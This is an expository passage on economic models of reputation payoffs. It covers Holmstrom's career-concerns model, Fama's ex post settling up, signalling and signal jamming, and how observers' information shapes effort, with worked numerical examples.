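# Linear reputation payoffs in economic models of career concerns and social image

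## What a reputation payoff is

In economics, a reputation payoff is the part of a person's payoff that depends on what other people believe about her. A manager cares whether employers think she is talented because their opinion determines her next salary. A blood donor may care whether his neighbours think he is generous. Economists have modelled both cases, and many of their models make the convenient assumption that the reputation payoff is proportional to the mean of observers' beliefs about the person's talent or generosity. Nothing else about those beliefs, such as how sure the observers are, affects the payoff. The assumption usually takes up a single line of a paper, so it is easy to miss.

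### The common parts

Every model of this kind has an agent, who acts, and observers, who form an opinion of the agent. The observers want to know a trait of the agent that they cannot see directly, which economists call the agent's type and write as θ. They start with a prior, which is a probability for each value θ might take. They then see some evidence s, such as a sales figure or a donation, and revise the prior by Bayes' rule, which weights each possible type by how likely that type was to produce the evidence. The revised probabilities are the posterior, and the average of θ under them is the posterior mean, E[θ|s].

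The agent's payoff is then

direct benefit − cost + μE[θ|s].

The direct benefit is what the agent gets from the action apart from anyone's opinion of it, such as current pay or the pleasure of helping. The cost is effort, time or money. The last term is the reputation payoff. It is linear in expected type because μ, the value the agent places on one more unit of expected type, is constant.

An agent who acts before the evidence comes in has to forecast it. Liang, in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, a set of lecture notes still in progress, therefore writes the payoff of a worker with a career ahead as an expectation of an expectation:

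E[ E(θ | X, â) | a ] − c(a).

Here X is the worker's performance, a is her actual effort, c(a) is the disutility of that effort, and â is the effort her manager assumes she makes. The inner expectation is the manager's estimate of her type, and the outer one is her forecast of that estimate. She has an incentive to work because she knows a and the manager only guesses at it.

### An example with two types

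Suppose a manager is either talented (θ = 1) or not (θ = 0), and employers think the two equally likely. She runs one project. Talented managers succeed 80% of the time and the others 20%. Out of 100 such managers, 40 of the 50 talented ones succeed, and so do 10 of the 50 untalented ones. An employer who sees a success should therefore put the probability of talent at 40 in 50, or 0.8. After a failure, the probability is 10 in 50, or 0.2. Because θ is either 1 or 0, the probability of talent is also the posterior mean of θ.

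The reputation payoff is the posterior mean multiplied by μ. If μ is 10, the manager's payoff is 8 after a success and 2 after a failure, compared with 5 at the start. Raising the posterior mean from 0.1 to 0.2 increases her payoff by as much as raising it from 0.8 to 0.9.

The payoff works in essentially the same way in other units. If a talented manager produces 200,000 a year and an untalented one 100,000, the posterior mean is 180,000 after a success and 120,000 after a failure, and with μ = 1 those figures could be her salary. The prior matters more than the units. If employers had started out 90% sure of her talent, a success would have raised their confidence only to about 97%, while a failure would have lowered it to about 69%. The weight μ is the same for both priors, but the evidence moves beliefs by different amounts.

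Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, applies Bayes' rule to managers who choose investment projects. If π is the prior probability that a manager is talented, q is a talented manager's chance of success and p is the overall chance of success, then the posterior probability of talent is qπ/p after a success and (1 − q)π/(1 − p) after a failure. He then assumes that the wage is linear in this posterior, which lets him treat the posterior itself as the manager's payoff.

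### Signalling and signal jamming

So far the manager has done nothing to influence the evidence. What she can do depends a good deal on whether she knows her own type.

Signalling means choosing an action that reveals a type the agent already knows. Suppose a person knows whether she is generous (θ = 1) or not (θ = 0), but her neighbours do not. Reputation aside, giving blood in public lowers a generous person's payoff by 2, counting the pleasure of helping, and an ungenerous person's by 12. Let μ be 10 again. If the neighbours believe that donors are generous and non-donors are not, donating raises the reputation payoff from 0 to 10. Generous people then gain 8 by donating, so they donate. Ungenerous people would lose 2, so they don't, and the neighbours' beliefs are correct. If μ were 15, ungenerous people would gain 3 by donating, and the neighbours could no longer infer from a donation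 that the donor is generous.

Signal jamming does not require such private knowledge. Suppose the manager knows no more about her talent than her employers do. By working late, which nobody sees, she can raise her chance of success by ten percentage points, whatever her talent. If employers don't suspect this, her reputation is still 0.8 after a success and 0.2 after a failure. Working late then raises her expected reputation by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, which raises her expected payoff by 0.6 when μ = 10. She therefore works late if the effort lowers her payoff by only 0.4.

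Employers can work this out too. Once they expect the late nights, a success impresses them less (the posterior is now 0.75) and a failure counts more heavily against her (0.125). Her average reputation returns to 0.5, but the late nights still lower her payoff by 0.4. If she went home early while employers assumed she was working late, her average reputation would fall to about 0.44. Her reputation payoff would then drop by more than 0.6, which exceeds the 0.4 she would save, so she keeps working late. Holmstrom compares this position to a rat race.

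The term "signal-jamming" comes from Fudenberg and Tirole (1986), *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation*, which describes an established firm that preys on a newcomer to interfere with the newcomer's attempt to learn from its current profit whether it has a future in the market. Everyone already knows what the established firm is like. The paper contrasts its theory with theories of "reputation effects", in which the predator wants to tell others something about itself. Holmstrom still thought the name suited his own approach. He explains that others see the agent's action only through noise, so the agent need not have any private information beyond what she has done.

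The two best-known models with a linear reputation payoff differ in whether the agent knows his own type. In Holmstrom's career-concerns model, the manager and the market begin with the same beliefs about her talent. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) keeps this assumption in its general version, where talent is "unknown to everybody" and the agent's reward is the posterior mean. The assumption is still the usual one. *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* (2026), for example, has agents act while uncertain of their own talent in order to rule out signalling. In Bénabou and Tirole's *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), by contrast, each agent knows how much he cares about the public good and about money, and observers infer this from what he does.

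An agent who knows she is good can expect accurate evidence to favour her, while one who knows no more than the observers has no reason to expect this. Most people are probably somewhere in between. Chung and Eső (2007), in *Signalling with Career Concerns*, study an agent who has private but imperfect information about his own productivity. He publicly chooses among actions that will reveal more or less about it, and the market then pays him his expected productivity.

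### Wages and esteem

Bénabou and Tirole allow two reasons why people might care about a posterior mean. A good reputation may be instrumental, helping them get something else, such as a better wage, a client or a more attractive partner. Or its value may be "purely affective", meaning that people enjoy esteem and dislike shame for their own sake.

Career concerns are of the instrumental kind. *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns* (2025) defines them as arising whenever labour markets use a worker's past performance to assess his ability and shape his future pay. Dewatripont and colleagues think they are especially strong in government, where formal incentive schemes are often crude and officials are thinking about elections, promotions or a later job in the private sector.

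On the affective reading, the observer can be the agent himself. Bénabou and Tirole suppose that a person knows his motives when he acts but may later forget them and remember only what he did. He then infers what kind of person he is from his actions, much as a stranger would. If his payoff from this judgment is proportional to his expected type, the mathematics is the same as for social esteem, and the term μE[θ|s] measures self-respect.

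In their model, μ is how much the agent cares about being thought generous multiplied by how visible the action is. This helps explain a finding by Patricia Funk, which they cite. When Switzerland introduced voting by mail, voting became easier, but overall turnout did not rise, and in small communes it fell. Neighbours could no longer see who had voted, so the reform reduced the weight on reputation as well as the effort of voting.

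The two readings also differ in what justifies a linear payoff. If the payoff is a wage, risk-neutral employers who compete for managers will pay each of them her expected output, and if output rises one for one with talent, the posterior mean enters the wage with a weight of exactly one. If the payoff is esteem, no comparable competition among neighbours determines how much esteem a person gains for each unit of expected generosity. Esteem might rise slowly at first and steeply near the top, or the reverse. Bénabou and Tirole say they take the reputation payoff to be linear "for simplicity".

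### Fama's claim and Holmstrom's model

The wage version grew out of an argument about large companies. A manager who is the sole owner of a firm bears the losses from his own shirking, but one who runs a firm for thousands of scattered shareholders may not, and economists had long worried about how he would use that freedom. Fama (1980), in *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm*, answered that the market for managers could discipline him without an elaborate contract, because his past successes and failures are information about his talents. He may lose nothing today when the firm does badly, but his future wages will suffer, like those of a coach whose team plays badly. Fama called this "ex post settling up".

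Fama gave three conditions for the settling up to be complete. Managers' talents and their taste for perks must be uncertain, so employers have to infer them at least partly from performance. Employers must use that information rationally. And the resulting wage changes must matter enough to managers to cancel the temptation to slack. Fama conceded that the third condition, put so generally, "amounts to assuming the desired result", and he turned to examples to give it some substance.

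In one of them he sets each year's wage equal to the output that employers expect from the manager, given his record. The manager's underlying productivity drifts at random from year to year, and employers see it only through noise. Their best forecast is then a weighted average of past outputs, with weights 1 − φ on last year, φ(1 − φ) on the year before, φ²(1 − φ) on the year before that, and so on. The number φ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the record is noisier. The argument depends on these weights adding up to one. If φ is one half and the manager produces 100 less than he should this year, his wage falls short by 50 next year, 25 the year after, then 12.5, and so on. With an interest rate of zero, he eventually pays back the full 100.

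That sum assumes an endless career. With φ at 0.9 and ten years left to work, the manager would pay back only about 65 of the 100. Fama acknowledged this limit, saying that the claim holds when the manager pays back very nearly all of the shortfall over the remaining years. He also thought that the penalty could exceed the shortfall. He observed that young economists can easily imagine that the quality of an article matters more for their own market value than for the publisher.

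The wage in this example is already a posterior mean with a weight of one, so Fama's paper contains the linear reputation payoff, though it doesn't point this out. The paper doesn't explicitly model how a manager decides how hard to work when his effort affects the evidence. Holmstrom modelled this decision and found that Fama's conclusion is correct under some narrow assumptions but wrong in general. He wrote his paper in April 1982 for a volume in honour of Lars Wahlback, the rector of a business school in Helsinki. The *Review of Economic Studies* published it almost unchanged in 1999, after other economists had already taken up the approach.

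The career models and the model of good deeds all reduce everything observers believe about a person to one expected number. The main gain is tractability, since an average is easy to compute and forecast. The losses are harder to see within these models, but a comparison with other payoffs reveals some of them. *Reputation without a Control Group* (2026) gives an adviser a reputation payoff of 2p − p², where p is the public's assessment of her, so each further improvement is worth less than the last. At p = 0.5, her payoff is 0.75. Evidence that would move p to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal chances would give her 0.66 on average, so she would rather avoid it, whereas an agent with a linear payoff would be indifferent.

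*Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025), a paper about AI agents that compete for jobs, defines reputation as the whole posterior distribution over a multidimensional type rather than as a single number. Suppose talent can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. An unknown newcomer and a veteran known to have a talent of 1/2 then have different reputations by this definition, but the linear payoff gives both μ/2.

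## Holmström's career-concerns model: reputation as a future wage

Holmström built his model to check Fama's claim, and it also provides the best justification for the linear reputation payoff. The payoff follows from how employers bid for a manager while they are still learning about her talent.

### From output to wage

The manager works for a number of years. In year t she produces

yₜ = θ + aₜ + εₜ,

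where θ is her talent, aₜ is her effort and εₜ is luck, all in units of output. Luck is zero on average and independent from one year to the next. Employers see the total but none of its parts. The manager knows how hard she worked, but she can't tell talent from luck any better than they can.

Everyone starts with the same belief, that θ is normally distributed with mean m and variance σθ². Luck is also normally distributed, with variance σε². Effort a gives the manager disutility g(a), and each extra unit of effort adds more disutility than the last. Employers pay her at the start of each year, and Holmström rules out contracts that tie her pay to that year's output.

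If a worker had only one year to work, she would make no effort, because she would already have been paid. The same would be true of a long career if employers knew her talent exactly, because they would learn nothing from her output. She makes an effort only because they are unsure of her talent and will treat this year's output as evidence of it.

Now take an employer who is deciding what to offer her for year t. If he doesn't mind risk, she is worth her expected output to him. If he offers less, a rival can outbid him and still make a profit, and if he offers more, he loses money on average. Her wage is therefore

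wₜ = E[θ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁] + aₜ*,

where aₜ* is the effort that employers expect of her. The first term is the posterior mean of her talent, with a weight of exactly one. The second depends on the year but not on her record, so she can ignore it when she considers how this year's output will change her later pay. What remains is the linear reputation payoff.

The derivation needs four premises:

- Employers compete for her, they are risk-neutral, and they all see her record. A lone employer could keep the benefit of good news about her talent for himself. Risk-averse employers would pay less for an untried manager than for a proven one with the same expected talent, so the wage would depend on the variance of their belief as well as its mean.
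- Output rises one for one with talent. If talent contributed f(θ) instead, employers would pay for the expected value of f(θ), and they generally couldn't work that out from the posterior mean of θ alone.
- Pay for a given year does not depend on that year's output. A bonus would give her a second reason to work, and the way bonuses interact with career concerns is a subject of its own.
- The manager is risk-neutral too. The wage is linear in expected talent whatever her tastes, but her payoff is linear only if an extra 1,000 is worth as much to her when she is rich as when she is poor.

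Competition would push the wage to expected output with any distribution, but normal distributions make the employers' learning simple. The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed output, so each extra unit of output raises it by the same amount. The posterior variance, as Liang notes, is the same whatever the output, so the manager can't change how sure employers are of her.

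With other distributions, an extra unit of output may raise the estimate a lot at some levels of output and hardly at all at others. *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* shows more generally that the marginal return to effort is the covariance between the wage and the Fisher score, a statistic that measures how strongly a given output indicates higher effort. For a single worker whose output is public, this covariance is the average amount by which an extra unit of output raises her wage.

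### Two years

A reputation can matter only if the model has at least two years, and much of the later literature uses exactly two. Liang solves this case with an effort cost of a²/2 and no discounting.

In year 2 the manager makes no effort, because there is no year 3, so her second wage is just the posterior mean of her talent. Everything depends on year 1. Employers see her output y, subtract the effort a* that they assume she made, and treat the rest as talent plus luck. Their estimate becomes

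(1 − k)m + k(y − a*), where k = σθ²/(σθ² + σε²).

The number k is the share of the variance in output that comes from talent. If she exerts effort a, she expects employers' estimate of her talent to be m + k(a − a*). One more unit of effort therefore raises her expected wage by k. Her marginal disutility of effort is a, so she chooses a = k. Employers can do the same calculation, so they assume a* = k.

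She would choose k whatever effort a* employers assumed, because a* doesn't affect what an extra unit of effort earns her. There is therefore only one equilibrium. This uniqueness depends on effort adding to talent instead of multiplying it. *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns* points out that additive effort makes performance equally informative about ability at every level of effort, which is how most of this literature avoids multiple equilibria.

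Suppose the variances of talent and luck are both 1. Then k is 1/2, and so is her effort. The efficient effort is 1, since a unit of effort adds one unit of output and its marginal cost reaches one at a = 1. Her effort is half the efficient level because employers attribute half of any surprise in output to luck. If luck had a variance of 3, they would attribute three-quarters of it to luck, and her effort would be only 1/4. If instead talent had a variance of 3 and luck a variance of 1, her effort would be 3/4.

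Employers correctly anticipate her effort. Her first-year output averages 10.5, they subtract 0.5, and her second wage averages 10, the same as if they had never looked at her record. She would still be worse off making no effort, because employers would subtract 0.5 anyway and her second wage would average 9.75. She would lose 0.25 to avoid effort that costs her 0.125. Working harder would also leave her worse off. An effort of 1 would raise her average second wage to 10.25, a gain of 0.25, but would cost her a further 0.375.

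The manager in the earlier example, who stayed late at the office to impress employers, got nothing for it in equilibrium. In this model, employers expect an effort of 0.5 and pay for it in advance, so her first wage is 10.5. Her expected payoff over the two years is 10.5 − 0.125 + 10 = 20.375. If employers ignored her record, she would make no effort, they would expect none, and she would get 20. If she could commit to the efficient effort, she would get 20.5. Career concerns thus give her three-quarters of the possible gain. The comparison with a rat race is fair in that she can't avoid the effort, but here being unable to avoid it makes her better off.

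### A long career with fixed talent

A longer career strengthens the incentive, because one good year raises every later wage. If her talent is fixed and both variances are 1, then by the start of year 3 employers' estimate is the plain average of the prior mean and her two outputs, each minus the effort they expected. Her first-year output now has a weight of 1/3. If she doesn't discount future wages, a unit of first-year effort earns her 1/2 + 1/3, or about 0.83, over a three-year career. Over a four-year career it earns her about 1.08, which is more than the unit of output it produces, so she works too hard.

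Holmstrom lets the career go on for ever and has the manager discount the future by a factor β per year. The general formula is easier to write with precisions, a precision being one divided by a variance, because each year's output adds the same amount, hε, to the precision of employers' belief. At the start of year s that precision is hₛ = h₁ + (s − 1)hε, and each earlier output has a weight of hε/hₛ in their estimate. The manager works until the marginal cost of effort equals the discounted sum of these weights over all the later years:

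g′(aₜ*) = β·hε/hₜ₊₁ + β²·hε/hₜ₊₂ + β³·hε/hₜ₊₃ + …

With equal precisions at the start, the weights on first-year output are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. At β = 0.9, a unit of first-year effort earns 0.9/2 + 0.81/3 + 0.729/4 + …, or about 1.56. The return then falls as employers grow surer of her:

| Year | Marginal return to effort |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.53 |
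| 20 | 0.32 |

If the disutility of effort a is a²/2, these numbers are also her effort levels. She works too hard for three years and too little in every later year, and her effort eventually falls towards zero.

This formula differs slightly from the one Holmstrom published, in which the sum starts in the year of the effort. Heinsalu (2018) corrected that error in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*. The additional term, hε/hₜ, would mean that this year's effort raises this year's wage, which employers have already paid. In the example, it would make the first-year return 2.56. Heinsalu also adds a condition that Holmstrom left out, which is that effort falls to zero only if even the smallest effort has some marginal cost. If the manager would willingly do some work without pay, her effort falls to that amount and stays there.

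This version of the model also implies that average pay falls over a career. Expected talent stays at m on average, while the effort that employers pay for in advance shrinks from 1.56 to almost nothing. An untried manager would earn more than a veteran with the same expected talent, but only because employers expect the newcomer to work harder. In most real careers pay rises, presumably because people get better at their jobs with experience, which the model leaves out.

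The early overwork is easier to recognise. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) said that career incentives can be strong enough to make bonuses unnecessary, but can also be too strong and lead to "wasteful pandering". He expects them to be stronger inside firms than in markets, because employees know whom they have to impress. Firms can weaken incentives that are too strong by basing raises and promotions on seniority. In the model, this makes next year's wage depend less on what this year's output reveals.

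### Talent that changes

When talent is fixed, effort fades because employers eventually learn how talented the manager is. Holmström prevents this by letting talent change randomly over time, so that θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + δₜ, where δₜ is a normal shock with mean zero and variance σδ². A manager might grow into the job, for instance, or fail to keep up with a new technology.

Each year's output now makes employers surer of her talent, but the drift makes them less sure again. Suppose luck has a variance of 1 and the drift a variance of 1/2. If employers' belief has a variance of 1 at the start of the year, seeing her output cuts it to 1/2 and the drift brings it back to 1. Their uncertainty is then the same at the start of every year, which Holmström calls the stationary state. If their uncertainty starts at any other level, it moves steadily towards this one.

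In the stationary state, employers form each new estimate by giving a weight of μ* to the old estimate and 1 − μ* to the latest output, less the effort they expected. (This μ* has nothing to do with μ, the value of a unit of reputation, which is simply one when the payoff is a wage.) If r is the variance of the drift divided by the variance of luck, then

μ* = 1 + r/2 − √(r²/4 + r).

When r is 1/2, as in the example, μ* is 0.5. It is close to one when talent hardly drifts, so employers rely mostly on their old estimate. When output contains little luck, μ* is close to zero and employers rely almost entirely on last year's result.

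An extra unit of output this year raises next year's wage by 1 − μ*, the following year's by μ*(1 − μ*), and so on. These are the weights in Fama's example, with μ* in place of his φ. Discounting them and adding them up gives the condition for stationary effort:

g′(a*) = β(1 − μ*)/(1 − βμ*).

With μ* = 0.5 and β = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. If the manager produces 100 less than she should, her future wages fall by about 82 in present value. This incentive is weaker than the 1.56 for a newcomer with fixed talent, because old results go out of date, but it doesn't fade over time.

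The incentive is weaker still when talent drifts slowly. If the variance of the drift is a hundredth of the variance of luck, the return drops to 0.46, because employers respond so slowly that discounting greatly reduces the value of the reward. If the variance of the drift is twice that of luck, the return is 0.87. The return cannot exceed β, because the earliest reward comes a year after the effort.

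Outside the stationary state, the weight on the old estimate changes from year to year. With μₜ as its value in year t, the condition for effort is

g′(aₜ*) = (1 − μₜ)(β + β²μₜ₊₁ + β³μₜ₊₁μₜ₊₂ + …).

Effort this year raises the next estimate by 1 − μₜ, and each later estimate keeps a fraction of that increase. Holmstrom's published general formula has an extra factor of μ in every term. Carried through to the stationary state, it would give 0.41 in the example instead of 0.82. It would also imply that effort disappears as output becomes a perfect measure of talent and effort, which is when effort is highest. Holmstrom's formula for the stationary state is correct, although it doesn't follow from his general formula. Heinsalu removed the extra factor and repaired a faulty step in the proof that effort moves steadily towards its stationary level. He found that Holmstrom's results remain qualitatively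 the same.

With r still at 1/2 and β at 0.9, the corrected formula gives a complete newcomer, about whom employers know almost nothing, a return to effort of about 1.47 in the first year, 0.96 in the second and 0.85 in the third. It then settles at 0.82. Holmstrom considers this decline the usual pattern, since employers normally know least about the young, and says it fits "casual empiricism (including introspection)". He also cites a 1981 study by Medoff and Abraham, who measured the productivity of different age groups within job categories and found some sign that the young were more productive. This is weak support, since the evidence was, as Holmstrom concedes, not overwhelming, and it bears on effort only if people of all ages in the same kind of job are about equally able.

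### When Fama's claim holds

If β equals one, the right-hand side of the stationary formula equals one for any value of μ*. The manager then makes the efficient effort, as Fama claimed, whether employers spread the penalty for a bad year over two years or twenty.

The result holds only if several conditions are met together. Talent must keep changing, and output must depend on it additively. The manager must be risk-neutral, care about wages in the distant future as much as next year's, and have a long enough career to collect them. Employers' uncertainty must also have settled at its stationary level. Before it does, effort can be far from efficient even without discounting. With β equal to one, the newcomer in the last example would have a first-year return of 1.78.

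Holmstrom found it striking that, without discounting, any drift in talent leads to efficient effort in the stationary state, whereas effort dies out if talent is fixed. Heinsalu shows that this comparison is not well defined. With fixed talent and no discounting, the weights 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … add up to infinity, so the formula gives unlimited effort. Even when talent drifts, the manager's undiscounted lifetime payoff is infinite and so has no maximum. One can still define her choice by the condition on marginal cost, as Heinsalu suggests, but it seems safer to treat Fama's result as the limit as β approaches 1. With μ* at 0.5, the return is 0.98 when β is 0.99 and 0.998 when β is 0.999.

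Wage risk is a separate problem. In the stationary example, year-to-year changes in the manager's wage have a standard deviation of about 0.7, more than two-thirds of the standard deviation of the luck in her output. This doesn't matter to a risk-neutral manager, but a risk-averse one would accept lower pay for a steadier wage, which the market in this model doesn't offer. Holmstrom calls risk aversion the most obvious reason why managers and firms would want an explicit contract.

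### When output is not linear in talent

Holmström regarded linearity as essential to efficient effort. He thought a general proof would be messy and argued from examples instead. His examples leave out luck, so employers who know the manager's effort can work out her talent exactly from one year's output. In the additive model, this would make effort efficient every year, as long as she doesn't discount the future.

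In one example, output is f(θ) + a, where θ is talent and a is effort. Effort still adds one for one, so the efficient level of effort hasn't changed. If f(θ) is e^θ and talent drifts with a standard deviation of 0.5 a year, an upward drift adds more to output than an equal downward drift takes away. Employers therefore expect a worker's talent to contribute 13% more next year than this year. If she puts in one more unit of effort than they expect, they mistake it for talent and raise her next wage by 1.13, so she works too hard.

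More generally, the return to effort is the expected ratio of next year's slope of f to this year's. It is above one if the slope f′ is a convex function of talent and below one if f′ is concave. Holmstrom's summary, that strong convexity leads to too much effort and strong concavity to too little, is a little loose because the condition is on f′, not f. For example, f(θ) = θ² is convex, but its slope is linear, so the return is exactly one as long as talent stays positive. The logarithm is concave, but its slope, 1/θ, is convex, so it leads to too much effort.

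The reputation payoff in this example is still linear if the manager's type is defined as her contribution f(θ) instead of θ. Employers still pay her expected contribution with a weight of one, but an extra unit of output today changes the contribution they expect next year by a different amount. A linear reputation payoff is therefore not enough for efficient effort. Employers' estimates must also respond to output in the right way.

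Holmstrom suggests that it may be more natural for effort a and talent θ to multiply, so that output is aθ and an able manager produces more per hour. If the disutility of effort is a²/2, the efficient effort is θ. He gives the manager's private return as θ² + σδ², compares it with θ, and concludes that managers with high perceived ability work too hard and those with low perceived ability work too little.

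There seems to be a mistake in this expression. With output in dollars, a talent of 0.5 and a drift variance of 0.01, the private return is 0.26, less than 0.5, so the manager works too little. If output is measured in cents instead, talent and effort must both be multiplied by ten to keep the model in the same form. The comparison becomes 26 against 5, so she works too much. Changing the unit can't change whether she works too much or too little, so the expression can't be right as it stands. The example does show why multiplying talent by effort complicates the learning, because a given rise in output points to a larger rise in talent if employers think she wasn't working very hard.

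In Holmström's last example, the reputation payoff itself is curved because employers assign managers to jobs according to their perceived ability. Suppose a manager with talent θ produces 10 + θ plus her effort in a routine job and 3θ plus her effort in a demanding one. Employers give her the demanding job once they expect her talent to be above 5. Although output is linear in talent within each job, another unit of expected talent raises her wage by 1 below 5 and by 3 above 5.

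Suppose that, in the two-year model, a manager starts in the routine job with an expected talent of exactly 5. Her expected talent is equally likely to end the first year above or below 5, so an extra unit of it is worth 2 to her on average. If there is no luck in output, her effort is 2, twice the efficient level. If talent and luck both have a variance of 1, employers attribute half of any surprise in output to talent, and her effort is 1. This is efficient only because the steeper reward for talent happens to offset the half of the surprise that employers attribute to luck.

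Holmström likens the job-matching case to a pure signalling model of schooling, in which students work hard for grades although the work itself produces nothing. A manager whose wage rises at an increasing rate with her reputation, as it does in this case, would also welcome a gamble with that reputation. This matters once she can choose investments as well as effort.

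## How observers' information, ratings and contracts change career incentives

Employers seldom have evidence as simple as a single, normally distributed output. They may learn only that a manager passed an exam, or they may see her colleagues' results as well as her own. Dewatripont and colleagues derived a formula for the career incentive that covers such cases, and one step of the derivation relies on the reputation payoff being linear.

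### The covariance formula

Let y be what employers see, and let f(y|a) be the likelihood of y when the manager's effort is a. Employers assume effort a* and pay her E[θ|y]. If she works a little harder than they assume, the wage for each y stays the same, but the likelihood of each y changes. Her return to effort is the sum, over all y, of the wage times the change in likelihood.

It helps to express that change as a proportion. The score, S(y), is the proportional change in the likelihood of y when effort rises slightly from a*. It is positive for evidence that hard work makes more likely and negative for evidence that hard work makes less likely. Because likelihoods always add up to one, the score averages zero. The return to effort is then the average of the wage times the score:

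E[ E[θ|y] × S(y) ].

The next step needs linearity. For any given y, the score is just a number, so E[θ|y] × S(y) equals E[θ × S(y) | y]. Averaging over all y gives E[θ × S(y)], by the law of iterated expectations. True talent has now replaced the employers' estimate of it. Since the score averages zero, this is the covariance of talent and the score, and the manager's equilibrium effort satisfies

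c′(a*) = cov(θ, S).

She has a strong incentive to work if the evidence that points to hard work also tends to come from talented people.

In the earlier two-type example, θ is either 1 or 0, with success rates of 80% and 20%. Effort is measured by how much it adds to a manager's chance of success, and employers are assumed to expect no effort. Her overall chance of success is 0.5, so the score is 1/0.5 = 2 after a success and −2 after a failure. Talented managers (θ = 1) have an average score of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, and half of all managers are talented, so E[θS] is 0.6. This equals the gap between her reputation after a success, 0.8, and after a failure, 0.2.

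If the payoff is a curved function V of the posterior mean, the return to effort is cov(V(E[θ|y]), S). Dewatripont and colleagues note that ordinary bonus contracts give a formula of the same form, with the worker's utility from pay in place of V. But θ can no longer replace E[θ|y], because the function of an average is not generally the average of the function. If V is the square root, the manager's return is √0.8 − √0.2, or about 0.45. Using θ instead of the estimate would wrongly give 0.6 again, because 0 and 1 are their own square roots.

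In the additive normal model, output y has mean m + a and variance σθ² + σε², and the score is (y − m − a*)/(σθ² + σε²). Talent θ is uncorrelated with the luck in y, so its covariance with the score is σθ²/(σθ² + σε²), the same k as before.

Many comparisons are easy when talent is normally distributed and effort adds to it, because the incentive then equals the variance of the posterior mean divided by the variance of talent, whatever the distribution of luck. In the two-year example, where talent and luck each have a variance of 1, the second-year wage has a variance of 1/2, so the return to effort is also 1/2. If employers learned only whether output was above or below its expected level, the wage would be 0.56 above or below its mean, with a variance of 0.32, and effort would fall from 0.5 to 0.32.

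### When better information lowers effort

Under an ordinary bonus contract, a firm can't lose by having better information about performance, because it can ignore what it doesn't need. But it can't stop the labour market from using that information, so better information strengthens career incentives only if it increases the reward for effort.

Dewatripont and colleagues compare a detailed report with a coarser one that lumps some results together. If, among the results that the coarse report combines, those that point to more effort also point to more talent, coarsening takes away a reward and reduces effort. If they point in opposite directions, coarsening increases effort. (The lemma as printed has the two cases the wrong way round, but its proof and the results built on it have them right.)

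Evidence about talent alone, such as an aptitude test, weakens the incentive. In the two-year example, a test whose error has a variance of 1 would halve employers' uncertainty about talent before they looked at output. They would then give output a weight of 1/3 instead of 1/2, so her effort would fall. Evidence about luck strengthens the incentive. If employers had data on market conditions that explained half of the variance of luck, the weight on output would rise to 2/3.

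Showing employers a noisy record of the manager's hours doesn't strengthen her career incentive to work. In the career model, employers already think they know her effort, so they attribute an unusually high figure to an error in the record and don't revise their opinion of her talent. An ordinary contract could still use the record to motivate her by tying her pay to it.

People can also improve their reputations by doing less. In one of the paper's examples, employers judge a machine operator by the condition of her machine, which is better if she is talented and worse if she uses it a lot. She enjoys work up to a point, and she loses utility equal to the square of the distance between her effort and that point. If she would choose an effort of 5 without inspections, and the variances of talent and noise are both 1, she chooses 4.75 when employers inspect the machine. She works less so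 that employers will attribute the machine's better condition to her talent.

The paper's pass/fail example shows that coarse grades can increase effort. A student's talent is 0, 1 or 5 with equal probability, and she doesn't know which. Working adds 1 to her grade. Suppose she works only if this raises employers' estimate of her talent by more than 0.5 on average. If employers see her exact grade and expect her not to work, working helps her only if her talent is 0, because they then mistake her for a 1. A grade of 2 or 6 would reveal that she had worked, so they would still infer a talent of 1 or 5. Her expected gain is 1/3, so she doesn't work. Now suppose employers see only whether her grade is at least 1. If they still expect no work, they estimate the talent of a student who passes at 3, the average of 1 and 5. Working raises her chance of passing from 2/3 to 1, an expected gain of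 1, so she works. Once employers expect this, everyone passes and the estimate falls to the overall average of 2, but her expected gain from working is 2/3, which is still enough.

This depends on the unusual distribution of talent, in which a few outstanding students raise the value of a bare pass. Dewatripont and colleagues show that full grades give the stronger incentive when talent and luck have bell-shaped (more precisely, log-concave) distributions, as in the normal example above. So hiding a single worker's results can be justified in particular circumstances, but not in general.

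In *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole argue that government officials have weaker incentives when their agency pursues several missions. Incentives are weaker still when the missions are "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders don't know which of them the agency is actually pursuing.

### When effort multiplies talent

The two-year model has only one equilibrium because effort adds to talent. Suppose instead that effort multiplies talent, so that output is

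y = θa + ε.

Suppose talent has a mean of 2, talent and luck each have a variance of 1, and effort a lowers the manager's payoff by a²/2. A later employer will pay her a wage equal to her expected talent.

If employers assume an effort of a*, they expect an output of 2a*. They respond to a surprise in output by raising their estimate of talent by a*/(1 + a*²) for each unit. One more unit of effort produces 2 more units of output on average, so it raises her expected wage by 2a*/(1 + a*²). Her marginal cost is a. In equilibrium her effort is what employers assume, so

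a = 2a/(1 + a²).

This equation has two nonnegative solutions, a = 0 and a = 1, and in each one employers' belief about her effort is self-fulfilling. If they think she makes no effort, they attribute output to luck alone and learn nothing from it, so she has no reason to work. If they assume an effort of 1, they adjust their estimate by half of any surprise, and an extra unit of effort earns her 1, so she chooses an effort of 1.

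The reputation payoff is exactly linear in both equilibria, so linearity doesn't guarantee a unique prediction. One more unit of expected talent is always worth the same amount, but the effect of output on expected talent depends on what employers assume about effort.

The equilibrium with no effort looks fragile. If employers assumed an effort of 0.1, she would choose about 0.2, and if they then assumed 0.2, she would choose nearly 0.4. If beliefs kept adjusting in this way, effort would move towards 1. But this argument depends on how people learn, which the model leaves out, and it wouldn't apply if a fixed cost of trying made small efforts pointless.

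If the manager's first employer pays for her expected output in advance, she is better off in the equilibrium with effort. She is paid 2 and bears an effort cost of 0.5, while in the other equilibrium she makes no effort and is paid nothing. Her later wage averages 2 in both.

### Topping up with bonuses

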